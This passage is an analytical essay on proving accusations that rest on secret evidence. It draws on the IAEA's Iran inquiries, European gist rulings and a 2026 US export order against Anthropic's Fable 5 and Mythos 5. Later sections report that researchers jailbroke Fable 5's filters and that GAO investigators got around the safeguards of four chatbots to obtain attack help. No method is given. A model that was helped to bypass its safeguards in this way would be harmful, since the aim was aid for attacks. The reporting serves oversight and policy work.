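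Judges' deference to the government is harder to fix. Louis Fisher, a constitutional scholar, argues that the Reynolds court could have ruled for the widows or had a judge read the report in private, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In 2008 Senators Kennedy and Specter introduced a bill that would have required judges to examine the evidence, but Congress never passed it. Supporters of the privilege answer that judges cannot tell which military details an enemy would find useful. Since 2009 the Justice Department has required the Attorney General's approval for each claim, and its policy forbids using the privilege to hide lawbreaking or embarrassment. That policy may have stopped some bad claims, but the department represents the government whose claims it reviews.

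Having a judge read the evidence privately would help with a document like the Reynolds report, because anyone can see that a page about heat shields contains no radar secrets. It would help less with Corvid 3's output, which a judge couldn't evaluate without a neutral scientist.

Openness doesn't guarantee that judges will be sceptical of the government either. The Washington court found "ample support" for the Pentagon's action, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), although a judge in California had found the parallel case against Anthropic baseless. The laws differed, but the Washington judges had also said in April that they were reluctant to manage the military's choice of AI during a war. The full court may be less deferential. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case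 Next?*, counts three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings favouring the executive, and expects it to hear this case.

Secrecy also slows cases down. The plaintiffs in Fazaga sued in 2011, and 11 years later the Supreme Court was still ruling on which procedure applied. CIPA cases need time for security clearances and closed hearings, and prosecutors can appeal a disclosure order before trial. Defenders of these delays answer that nobody can take back a secret once it is disclosed, and that settling disputes over disclosure early prevents a trial from collapsing halfway through.

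That reply is less convincing for AI, because Halden might replace Corvid 3 several times during the litigation. The California court took less than six months to decide Anthropic's case on a public record. An accuser should therefore use the slow procedures only for the one or two propositions that depend on a secret.

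## The IAEA's reliance on state intelligence about Iran

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) employs scientists who can test secret evidence, whereas a judge who reads it in private can rarely tell whether it is true. But the agency has no spies, and much of what it knew about possible weapons work in Iran came from other governments, some of them hostile to Iran. It set out this material on 8 November 2011 in a long annex to a routine report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council*.

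The annex called the information "overall, credible" and concluded that Iran had done work relevant to developing a nuclear explosive, though it did not claim that Iran had built a bomb. It said the work was part of a structured programme until the end of 2003 and that some of it might still be going on.

### Where the information came from

The core of the case was a set of papers that the agency called the "alleged studies documentation". One member state told the agency about them in 2005. The annex doesn't name the state, but press reports identified it as the United States and traced the papers to a laptop from Iran. The papers ran to more than a thousand pages of letters, reports, slides, videos and engineering drawings, and described a project to fit a new payload to a missile.

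More than ten member states supplied other material, such as financial records and details of individuals' travel. The agency added satellite images, scientific papers, its own inspection results and what Iran had told it. Its staff also interviewed people, including a member of the smuggling network that had sold nuclear technology to Iran.

The IAEA said it believed this information because the sources were varied and independent, and they agreed on the technical content, the people and organisations involved, and the dates. It said the information also fitted what it already knew about Iran's nuclear programme. Agency staff had met several times with the state that supplied the core papers to ask where the papers came from and how the state had examined them.

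### What each check could and could not show

| Check | What the agency did | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Compared names, dates and measurements across the sources | The sources may have copied one another |
| Technical plausibility | Studied whether the engineering made sense, and what it could be for | A skilled forger could get it right, or the work could be real but not nuclear |
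| Procurement | Looked for purchases that matched the alleged work | Most of the items also had ordinary uses |
| Interviews | Met a foreign weapons expert, and confirmed by three routes that he had worked in Iran | He may have been there for another reason; Iran said he helped to make tiny industrial diamonds |
| Site visits | Went to the Parchin military complex twice in 2005 | Inspectors may look in the wrong building |

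The last of these errors happened at Parchin. Inspectors used satellite images to choose which parts of the site to visit, and they did not choose the building that the agency later suspected of housing a chamber for explosives tests. They found nothing relevant, but this was very weak evidence of Iran's innocence.

The agency handled the missile papers more cleverly. It asked experts from countries that had not supplied the papers what payload the drawings could be for, and they ruled out every plausible alternative to a nuclear one. Iranian officials called the papers fakes, but at a meeting in Tehran in May 2008 they agreed that the work, if real, would amount to a nuclear weapons programme, so the only remaining dispute was whether the papers were genuine.

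### When ten sources are really one

Reports that reach an inspectorate from several governments can all come from one person or file. Allied services share intelligence and often hide its origin even from each other. An informant may talk to two services, and a government may pass on an ally's report as its own. The agency had seen this happen over Iraq, when several governments received reports that Iraq was trying to buy uranium from Niger, and some of those reports were based on a set of forged letters. Once the agency obtained the letters, it quickly showed they were forged, partly because one bore the name of a foreign minister who had left office years before.

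The effect on an assessor's confidence can be large. Suppose that an assessor sees a 20 per cent chance of a breach and then receives reports of it from three governments. Each would receive such a report 80 per cent of the time if the breach were real, and 20 per cent of the time if it were not. If the reports are independent, each multiplies the odds by four:

(20 ÷ 80) × 4 × 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or about 94 per cent

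If all three reports come from one informant, they multiply the odds by four only once, and the assessor's confidence should be 50 per cent. The assessor usually doesn't know whether they share a source. A 30 per cent chance that they do lowers the figure from 94 to about 70 per cent, because three false reports are much more likely to come from one mistaken informant than from three separate mistakes.

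A reader who remembered only the phrase "more than ten Member States" would have thought two sections of the annex much better supported than they were. The section on preparations for a nuclear test relied on one state, which had also supplied the core papers. A second state told the agency that the safety arrangements in those papers resembled those nuclear powers had used. This helps to interpret the papers, but it isn't a second report that Iran did the work. The section on the warhead's firing system relied on the core papers alone.

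### Iran's objections, and Robert Kelley's

In a 117-page reply to the IAEA in May 2008, Iran confirmed some of the names, places and organisations in the papers but dismissed the allegations as based on "forged" documents. Iran also pointed out that the files were electronic, so anyone could have altered them. The IAEA answered that forgery was unlikely because the papers were so numerous, detailed and complex.

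That is a good argument against forgery by an amateur. It is weaker against forgery by a state, which has the resources to produce a thousand pages, and weaker still against the possibility that someone slipped a few false pages into a genuine archive. Iran's confirmation of the names doesn't prove the documents are authentic either, since a competent forger would use real names.

Iran also complained that it never saw the originals. The agency had told its Board of Governors in 2008 that it held much of the material only in electronic form and had no authority to give Iran copies. Even if an accused state receives a summary, it needs the file itself to detect a forgery. The restriction therefore weakened the agency's case too, because the best available evidence that a document is real is that the accused state has examined it and found nothing wrong.

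Robert Kelley, an American nuclear engineer who had helped lead the agency's inspections in Iraq, accepted that Iran had once done suspicious work but thought the annex contained little new. In January 2012 he wrote that all but three of its items were undated or described events before 2004. The annex attributed two of those three only to member states, so outsiders could not judge them. He also argued that the chamber at Parchin was poorly suited to the tests the agency suspected. The journalist Gareth Porter went further and argued that the core papers were fakes, partly because the drawings showed a missile nose that Iran was already replacing. The mismatch needed explaining, but engineers do sometimes work from an outdated design.

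Other critics thought the agency depended too much on the states that supplied its intelligence. In November 2012, officials from a country critical of Iran gave the Associated Press a graph that they said came from Iranian weapons calculations. Outside physicists soon found that its numbers were inconsistent. Either a forger or an Iranian scientist could have made the error, so a technical mistake is weaker evidence of forgery than it seems. The agency's head, Yukiya Amano, would neither confirm nor deny that his staff had the graph. In a 2012 commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Mark Hibbs warned that the agency's credibility would suffer seriously if it did not vet such data rigorously and handle it carefully.

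Heinonen, who had run the agency's inspections department until 2010, considered the annex's evidence detailed but thought gaps remained in what the agency knew.

### What four more years of inquiry changed

In July 2015, alongside its nuclear deal with six world powers, Iran agreed to answer the IAEA's questions. The agency published the results that December in its *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015).

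The agency upheld the main claim, concluding that Iran had made a coordinated effort before the end of 2003, though the work never went beyond feasibility studies, scientific studies and acquiring some of the relevant skills. Inspectors visited two workshops described in the core papers and found that their features and equipment matched the descriptions. This shows that whoever wrote the papers knew the workshops, but the writer could have been either an Iranian engineer or a well-informed spy.

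The agency withdrew or softened several other claims:

- Work after 2003 was not part of a coordinated effort, and there were no credible indications of any after 2009. The annex had suggested that some might still be going on.
- Inspectors had measured 19.8 kilograms less uranium at a laboratory than the 270.7 kilograms that Iran declared. On re-examination, the amount in question fell within the normal uncertainty of such accounts.
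- One of the signs that Iran had made a particular weapon component was weaker than the agency had thought.
- The annex had placed a large explosives experiment in "the region of" Marivan, a town near the border with Iraq. The agency now believed that it took place at a location called "Marivan", which need not be anywhere near the town.

The last correction matters because Iran had offered inspectors a visit to the Marivan region in 2014. If the experiment took place elsewhere, the inspectors could have searched the region thoroughly, found nothing and wrongly cleared Iran.

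Some of Iran's explanations were unconvincing. Iran said it had developed a type of detonator to prevent accidents, and in 2014 it listed five accidents as proof. The IAEA found that the accidents did not fit the programme's timing and were unrelated to it. Iran listed six more in 2015, at least one of which did not appear to involve a detonator. But the IAEA acknowledged that civilian and conventional military use of such detonators was growing.

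At Parchin, the evidence had deteriorated before the agency could examine it. The annex described the suspected building publicly in November 2011, and the agency asked to see it in February 2012. Satellite images then showed Iran covering the building, replacing parts of its walls and roof, demolishing five nearby structures and scraping the ground. Amano finally entered the building in September 2015 and found no chamber. Iran said it had always stored chemicals for explosives there, but samples contained no trace of them. The agency concluded that the evidence did not support Iran's account and that the alterations had "seriously undermined" its ability to check. The evidence against Iran's account made the agency's own more likely but did not prove it.

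In December 2015 the Board adopted a resolution on the assessment, as World Nuclear News reported in *IAEA adopts final assessment on Iranian nuclear program*, and closed its inquiry. Amano called his report "factual, technically sound and balanced", according to the IAEA. Iran's Tasnim news agency opened its story, *IAEA Releases Report on PMD in Iran’s Nuclear Program*, by saying that the IAEA had no credible indications of suspicious work, but that opening leaves out the coordinated effort before 2003.

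### The archive and the finding of June 2025

In January 2018, Israeli agents broke into a Tehran warehouse and took about 55,000 pages and a similar number of digital files, which Israel described as Iran's nuclear weapons archive. The documents described the AMAD Plan, the pre-2003 programme named in the annex. Iran had told the agency in 2015 that no such programme existed, and it called the documents fakes.

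The archive agreed closely with the annex, but this was weaker confirmation than it seems, because Israel might have been a source for some of the earlier intelligence, and since 2011 a forger could have read the annex and written documents to match. New details that inspectors could check on the ground were more valuable. In 2019 and 2020 they took samples at three places that Iran had never declared, including a warehouse that Israel's prime minister had publicly named, and found particles of processed uranium at all three, which forged documents could not explain. Iran suggested that saboteurs might have planted the uranium, but the agency did not find Iran's explanations technically credible.

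One of the sampled places was called Marivan, and it was in the south of the country, hundreds of kilometres from the town.

In 2015 the agency found no credible indications that Iran had diverted nuclear material for possible military purposes. In May 2025 it reported that Iran had used undeclared nuclear material in a structured programme that lasted until the early 2000s. The 2015 assessment, which corrected the annex's overly alarming account of recent work, was therefore too reassuring about the older programme.

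On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. It based the finding on Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and sites. The Board did not have to decide whether every page of the archive was genuine, because the agency had taken the samples itself and Iran was obliged to explain them. The Board did not find that Iran was building a bomb, and Rafael Grossi, who had succeeded Amano, said days later that the agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build one.

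By then the distinction made little practical difference. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Iranian officials accused Grossi of supplying a pretext for the attacks. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in early July, and the inspectors left. The two sides agreed in September on how to resume inspections, but Iran abandoned the agreement after United Nations sanctions returned. In November the agency still couldn't verify what had happened to Iran's highly enriched uranium. Israel's plans may not have depended on the Board's vote, but an inspectorate has to consider that others may act on its finding as if it established more than it does.

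### Does protecting intelligence make states share more?

Governments would share fewer secrets with the agency if they feared it would leak them. In *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argue that a government with evidence of another's violation weighs an "incrimination benefit" against an "adaptation cost". The benefit is what it gains if others accept the accusation, and the cost is the harm it suffers when the target learns how it was caught and changes its behaviour. Their book *Secrets in Global Governance* gives an example from the wars in Yugoslavia. After Germany released photographs taken by drones, Serbian forces went back to mass graves and scattered the evidence.

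Publishing only the conclusion exposes less sensitive information but is also less convincing, because the accuser usually has an interest in the outcome and readers cannot check the claim. Alternatively, an international organisation with a secure system can read the sensitive details, judge them and publish its own conclusion.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government gains 10 units if its accusation is accepted and loses 14 if its source is exposed. It stays silent rather than go public. If it tells the agency in confidence, the accusation might be worth only 7, since the public sees less evidence. But if the chance of a leak is 10 per cent, the expected loss is only 1.4, so telling the agency is worthwhile. This holds until the chance of a leak reaches 50 per cent. The agency's protection of the source therefore doesn't have to be perfect, which fits what Carnegie and Carson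 heard in interviews. One official told them that member states expected a few countries known for cyber espionage to get into some of his organisation's systems, but kept using those systems anyway.

To test the theory, Carnegie and Carson collected new data on intelligence disclosures to the IAEA and analysed every known case of nuclear proliferation. They found that when the agency protected intelligence better, governments shared more of it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell.

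The result is plausible, but the cause is hard to establish. The agency began to rely more on outside information after 1991, when inspectors discovered that Iraq had hidden a large weapons programme. That discovery gave governments a reason to share more regardless of the agency's security, and the end of the Cold War changed many countries' nuclear plans at about the same time. Governments also keep these disclosures secret. Apart from the agency's own files, the study's archive consists largely of documents from American collections, so it probably reveals more about American sharing than about other countries' sharing.

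Carnegie and Carson acknowledge that sharing also gives governments influence, because they can "turn the spigot" on for a rival and off for a friend. Even if every document an agency receives is genuine, the agency may end up scrutinizing only the enemies of countries with good spies. Acton (2014) concludes in *International Verification and Intelligence* that sharing is risky for both inspectorates and intelligence services, but that arms control can't be verified effectively without it.

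### A tip about Corvid 3

Suppose a foreign intelligence service tells an AI inspectorate that Halden switched off Corvid 3's filters for a government client on three days in March. The service won't let the inspectorate show the tip to anyone. What should the inspectorate do?

The inspectorate should secure the evidence before revealing where it intends to look. Iran took months to alter Parchin, but an engineer can edit a log in minutes. The inspectorate could require all developers to publish a daily hash of their logs, so that any later change could be detected. It could then ask Halden for the whole quarter's logs, so that Halden could not tell which three of some 90 days mattered. This would also help protect the informant.

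The inspectorate should also ask the intelligence service whether its report comes from the same person or file as the report the inspectorate received from the service's ally. The service can answer this without naming anyone. If it refuses, the inspectorate should count the two reports as one.

Before showing Halden any evidence, it can ask whether running the model without filters for that client would cross the red line. A company that says yes can't easily claim later that the filters were unimportant. Iran's answer to a similar question in 2008 ended the argument about what the missile papers meant.

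The tip should not count towards the finding. The inspectorate can test this by deleting the tip from the draft and asking whether the remaining evidence proves all five propositions. If it doesn't, the inspectorate has grounds to continue investigating but not to accuse Halden. A search that finds nothing should not clear Halden unless the inspectorate is confident that it looked in the right place.

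For each claim in its published finding, the inspectorate could state how many separate origins the evidence has and whether its own staff confirmed it. A single grade for the whole finding, such as "overall, credible", would hide the weak parts. A label such as "one origin, not confirmed" reveals nothing about the informant, and with such labels, readers of the 2011 annex would have known which sections to doubt.

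None of this corrects for information the service withheld. The inspectorate can ask the service, and governments friendly to Halden, for evidence that points the other way. It should also inspect some developers chosen at random. Otherwise it will mostly find breaches at companies that foreign services already watch, and a low count elsewhere will look like compliance.

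## Telling the accused enough to answer

An inspectorate need not show Halden a tip that it leaves out of its finding. But it does need to disclose something about the evidence it relies on, because Halden may be the only party able to explain that evidence. If the government tells Halden only that Corvid 3 "assisted weapons development", Halden can deny the claim but can't check it. If the government adds the date, the model version, the kind of help and how much the tester already knew, Halden can search that day's logs and see which filters were running. It might discover that the tester used a version Halden never sold.

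European courts have worked out, mostly in terrorism and sanctions cases, how much an accused party must be told. The main method is to give the accused a gist, a summary of the secret evidence that is specific enough to answer. A security-cleared special advocate can also read the secret file and argue for the accused in a closed hearing. In some sanctions cases, an independent reviewer also examines the accusation.

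### How specific a gist has to be

After the attacks of September 2001, Britain detained foreign terrorism suspects without trial if it could not deport them. A tribunal heard their appeals partly in closed hearings, where special advocates represented them. In *A and Others v United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the government could use secret evidence. But it held that a special advocate cannot help much unless the accused knows enough about the allegations to give useful instructions. A hearing is unfair if the accused is told only general assertions and the decision rests mainly on secret evidence.

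The court applied this test to nine men separately. Five knew about particular purchases, documents or meetings that the government considered suspicious, and the court found that this was enough. Two others knew that the government suspected them of raising money for terrorists. They had seen evidence about the money, but not the evidence linking it to terrorism. The last two knew little more than that they were accused of belonging to certain extremist groups. The court ruled in favour of these last four men.

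The cases about money are a useful guide for AI. If the government told Halden which questions Corvid 3 had answered but didn't explain why it thought the answers would help someone make a weapon, Halden would not know the part of the accusation it most needed to dispute.

Later in 2009, Britain's highest court applied the ruling to control orders, which imposed curfews and other restrictions on suspects. In *AF (No 3)*, the judges rejected the argument that disclosure is unnecessary when nothing the suspect could say would change the result. Lord Phillips quoted an earlier judge's warning that open and shut cases sometimes turn out not to be. Suspects must know enough about the allegations to give effective instructions, but they need not learn the sources or every detail of the evidence.

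Lord Hoffmann agreed only because he felt bound by the European court's decision, which he thought was wrong and might destroy the control order system. The Home Secretary later revoked AF's order instead of disclosing more. The ruling therefore made the government choose between providing an adequate summary and giving up that part of its case, a choice similar to the one American substitution rules create in criminal trials.

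The European Union's Court of Justice took a similar approach in two cases in 2013. ZZ, a man with French and Algerian nationality, had lived in Britain for about 15 years when the British government refused to let him return. The court held that he must learn "the essence of the grounds" for the refusal. The government could withhold the evidence itself only if it satisfied a judge that disclosing it would harm national security.

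*Kadi II* concerned Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whose assets the EU had frozen because a UN committee listed him as a supporter of al-Qaeda. Most of the committee's reasons were specific enough for him to answer. The exception alleged that firms he owned in Albania had passed money to extremists, but did not identify the firms, the dates or the extremists. Kadi answered the other reasons, and the EU authorities produced no evidence to support them, so he won. A good gist lets the accused respond, but the accuser still has to prove the allegation.

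### When the accused is a company or a state

In October 2009, the British Treasury banned the country's financial firms from dealing with Bank Mellat, a large Iranian bank that it accused of helping to finance Iran's nuclear programme. The bank went to court, and in 2010 the Court of Appeal held that the rule in *AF (No 3)* protected it too. The Treasury had to give the bank enough information to refute the main allegations, if it could, rather than merely deny them.

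The Supreme Court struck down the ban in 2013. A majority held that the Treasury should have warned the bank and let it respond before imposing the ban. A smaller majority held that it was irrational to single out Bank Mellat, because the risk the Treasury described applied to Iranian banks generally. The court had held its first ever closed hearing at the government's request, but found nothing in the secret material that affected the outcome. The bank sued for more than £1 billion in damages, and the government settled in 2019.

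EU courts have also protected companies. In 2013, one reviewed a freeze on the assets of Fulmen, an Iranian firm that the EU said had supplied electrical equipment to a secret nuclear site. EU governments refused to show the court any of their evidence because it came from confidential sources. The court held that a bare allegation was not enough. Earlier that year, a lower EU court had rejected the argument that, as an arm of the Iranian state, Bank Mellat could not claim fundamental rights.

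But companies do not automatically get all the protection that people do. *A and Others* concerned detention, which a company can't suffer. The amount of disclosure also depends partly on what the accused stands to lose. In *Tariq v Home Office* (2011), an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance brought a discrimination claim. The Supreme Court held that he had no absolute right to a gist, partly because his liberty was not at stake. By that reasoning, Halden would have a stronger claim to a gist if the government banned Corvid 3 than if it refused to buy it.

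An accused state has even less protection. The European Convention on Human Rights lets people, companies and other private organisations complain about governments, but a government can't claim those rights for itself. An AI treaty would need to explicitly give accused states and companies a right to a gist.

### The trouble with special advocates

In December 2011, 57 special advocates told the British government that closed hearings were inherently unfair and did not work effectively. A special advocate can talk freely to the accused before reading the secret file. Afterwards, the advocate needs the court's permission to contact the accused about the case, and the government sees the proposed message. Special advocates rarely asked for permission because a question might reveal their strategy. They also complained about late disclosure and the lack of any practical way to call expert witnesses.

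Ministers replied that special advocates were effective and that courts could already permit contact. Even a harmless-looking question might tell a suspect what the secret evidence was. They also argued that some cases could not be tried at all without closed hearings. The government had paid settlements to former Guantánamo Bay detainees in 2010, and it said it could not defend those cases properly without secret evidence. Parliament extended closed hearings to many more civil cases in 2013. Sir Duncan Ouseley, a retired judge who reviewed the new system in 2022, recommended better support for special advocates.

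The ministers' argument is weaker when the government is the accuser, because it can drop an accusation that it is unwilling to explain.

The lack of experts would be especially damaging in an AI case. A lawyer reading Halden's logs might miss a line showing that the tester had used an old version, and could not ask the company's engineers about it. The special advocate should have an independent engineer with the same access. Both should interview Halden's staff at length before opening the file. Afterward, they could request more logs than they needed, as the inspectorate would to protect its tip.

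Independent review can correct other mistakes. In 2009 the UN Security Council created an ombudsperson to examine requests for removal from its al-Qaeda sanctions list. Since 2011, the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove someone has taken effect after 60 days unless the whole sanctions committee disagrees or sends the case to the Council. The committee removed Kadi in 2012, after an ombudsperson reviewed his case. But the ombudsperson cannot force governments to share secret evidence. Even a reviewer who sees all the evidence doesn't know what Halden knows about its own model, so review should supplement a gist rather than replace it.

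### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government issued an export-control order that made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The order required a licence for foreign access. Although the government never formally found that a model had crossed an agreed limit, the case shows how little a company may learn before it loses a product.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They were versions of the same system, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for general use and had filters to block dangerous hacking tasks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, or a way to get around some of Fable 5's filters.

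Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon shared its findings with officials on the evening of 11 June, and that at least five other companies also contacted them. POLITICO's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) cites a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who said the company was responding to a government request for feedback.

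On 12 June, senior officials held several calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The two sides disagree about those calls, and nobody has published a record of them. Most of the officials and people close to Anthropic who described the calls were unnamed.

| Disputed point | Government side | Company side | What is known from other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials asked for | Officials begged for hours for cooperation and a voluntary withdrawal | Officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the models | Anthropic did not withdraw them before the order |
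| What they explained | They had "proof" from Amazon, which the NSA had examined | They gave no details of the threat in the first call | Neither the proof nor the NSA's assessment is public |
| Whether Anthropic would fix the problem | Amodei dismissed it as isolated and would not commit to pausing the model | Anthropic never refused to fix anything | Anthropic later added a new filter |
| How serious the jailbreak was | It gave access to Mythos's dangerous hacking abilities | It revealed only minor flaws that other models could find | Amazon's report is unpublished |

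Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) quotes a senior official blaming Anthropic's "recklessness". A company source told the same outlet that Anthropic's executives had been in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. The officials' complaint was that Anthropic had responded too casually to a serious warning, not that it had broken a particular rule. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, made the same complaint publicly.

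The order arrived at 5.21 that afternoon. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the letter "did not provide specific details of its national security concern". Two news agencies later saw copies. Bloomberg reported, in The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Reuters reported, in iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, that he did give a reason, warning of an unacceptable risk that the models would reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern.

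Both accounts can be true if Lutnick named a general risk, as the law seems to require, but did not give the facts behind it. In that case, Anthropic could not have answered him any better than Kadi could answer the claim about Albania.

The order covered every foreign national, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that night.

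### Two weeks of joint review

On 15 June, Anthropic's technical staff met officials and researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), NIST's AI testing unit. The talks ended that day without an agreement, according to WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026). Officials still believed that users could disable some of Fable 5's safeguards and reach Mythos's hacking abilities.

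More than 80 security executives and experts supported Anthropic by asking the government to lift the restrictions, according to iTnews. Katie Moussouris, the head of a security company, thought the government's response was out of proportion to Amazon's report, which Anthropic had shown her. Her opinion is better informed than those of people who had not read the report, but Anthropic chose to consult her.

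Anthropic's main defence was a comparison with weaker models. Fable 5 had found several software flaws in Amazon's tests and, in one case, had written code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. All eight models it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

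If these results are right, Amazon's examples show almost no uplift over tools people already had, but they do not show what the jailbreak could do elsewhere. To find that out, testers would have to try it on flaws that Mythos 5 can find and weaker models cannot. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had not exposed any of Mythos's unique abilities, but it did not publish the test results in enough detail for outsiders to check. The government has not published any test results of its own.

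On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners. He wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for them, according to Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026). Fable 5 stayed offline even though it had more safeguards, but anyone could use it, whereas the Mythos 5 partners had been chosen by name.

The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. Lutnick said officials had worked closely with the company for two weeks to "analyze and approve" the model, as Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* reports. President Trump said Amodei had "responded very responsibly", according to Jacobs in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval*.

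By then Anthropic had built a filter that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) also attributes that description to Anthropic, so CAISI's opinion is known only from the company whose safeguards it tested.

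The lifting of the order does not show who was right, because officials may have decided either that the danger had been small from the start or that the new filter had removed a serious one. Lutnick's statement is consistent with both explanations.

### What officials could have written on the first day

A gist did not need to reveal how the jailbreak worked. On 12 June, officials could have sent Anthropic something like this:

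> On 11 June, a company reported a way around Fable 5's public filters. The model then found several software flaws and wrote code to exploit one of them. We believe the same technique could expose more serious flaws. Two of your engineers may read the report today, and we will consider their reply before deciding whether to restrict the model.

Anthropic would have learned from this which model and safeguards the accusation concerned, what the model had done, and why officials thought it was dangerous. It could then have begun its comparison with weaker models immediately. Its engineers also needed to know the technique to repair the filter, so hiding it from them would have left the public less safe.

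Anthropic did learn some of this on the day. Amodei argued during the calls that the jailbreak was narrow, so he must have known roughly what officials were worried about. By that night the company had seen a demonstration and a report that it believed was the basis for the order, but it says the government itself had offered only verbal evidence. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports an official's explanation, apparently missing from Lutnick's letter, that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos. If officials could tell a journalist this, they could have put it in the letter.

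Officials may have had better reasons for withholding other facts. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* cites one unnamed person who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. If the suspicion came from intelligence, describing it might have exposed the source or warned the group. But if it helped to justify the order, Anthropic could have disproved every claim about the jailbreak and still not have answered the whole case. Officials could have told the company that they suspected unauthorised foreign access during a certain period, and asked for all its access logs from that period, without explaining the basis for their suspicion.

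Speed is another possible reason. Less than a day passed between Amazon's report and the order, and officials believed that anyone could use the jailbreak in the meantime. That could justify restricting the model before hearing a full defence, but not failing to send written reasons afterwards, since a few sentences take only minutes to write.

Officials may also have followed their usual practice. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the Commerce Department regularly sends companies private letters requiring export licences, but had never sent one this broad. Those letters usually concern sales to particular customers, and a company told not to sell chips to one Chinese buyer may need little explanation. A company that has to withdraw a product from all its users needs much more. Officials have not said which of these reasons,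 if any, applied.

European rules do not bind the American government, but the letter would almost certainly have failed by their standard. The calls and Amazon's report may have given Anthropic enough to answer the claim about the jailbreak, but they would not have been enough to answer the claim about Chinese access, if officials relied on it. Under *Bank Mellat*, a court would also have asked why only one company had to withdraw its models. Officials told Axios that no other company's models had reached the level of Mythos. That is a better answer than the Treasury had, but it does not address Anthropic's claim that other models could do everything in Amazon's report.

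### A shared scale for rating jailbreaks

The dispute arose partly because the two sides had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. In July, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it.

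The rating combines scores for four things:

- **Capability gain** is the uplift that the jailbreak gives an attacker. If the score is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could learn the technique. A public technique gets the full score, while one that a trusted researcher keeps confidential can score zero.

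Adding the scores gives a minimum rating. Assessors can raise it, for example if no quick repair is possible, but they can't lower it.

The capability score, like a finding about uplift, depends on the date. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. If a jailbroken model had found it in December 2021, before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. The same discovery today would rate CJS-0 because every scanner can detect the flaw.

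Based on Anthropic's own test results, Amazon's jailbreak would probably also rate CJS-0. Officials who believed that it gave access to Mythos's full abilities would rate it much higher. The scale would have shown that the two sides disagreed about capability gain, which testers can measure, though it would not have ended the disagreement.

The scale also needs a neutral assessor, because the developers drafting it have an interest in low scores. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for many leading developers. He writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that the developers listen to reports of jailbreaks but dispute their severity, set their own repair deadlines and don't guarantee that they will act.

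If a neutral assessor did the scoring, the four scores could be part of a gist. A company would learn from them whether an accuser was worried about one dangerous ability or many, and a government could publish them without describing the technique.

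## Publishing a finding with parts removed

The gist in the Fable 5 example was meant only for Anthropic. The public usually gets a redacted finding, meaning one published after the accuser has removed the protected parts. Readers then have to judge the accusation without the best evidence for it.

In November 2026 the congressional auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) published something close to a redacted finding about four leading AI products. GAO said that all four had given its investigators information that could help someone carry out an attack, but it withheld much of the proof. It did not claim that anyone had crossed an agreed limit.

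### Four chatbots and two scenarios

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026, GAO-27-108814) describes tests that investigators ran in the spring of 2026 without the companies' knowledge. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked GAO to investigate malicious uses of commercial AI. GAO chose the four most-used platforms, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and randomly assigned each one a scenario and a letter from A to D. Investigators asked platforms A and B for help with a mass-casualty bombing, and platforms C and D for help with an attack on the electrical grid. All four platforms resisted in some way, such as by refusing a request or suspending an account, but investigators got around the safeguards on every platform, in no more than 12 hours each.

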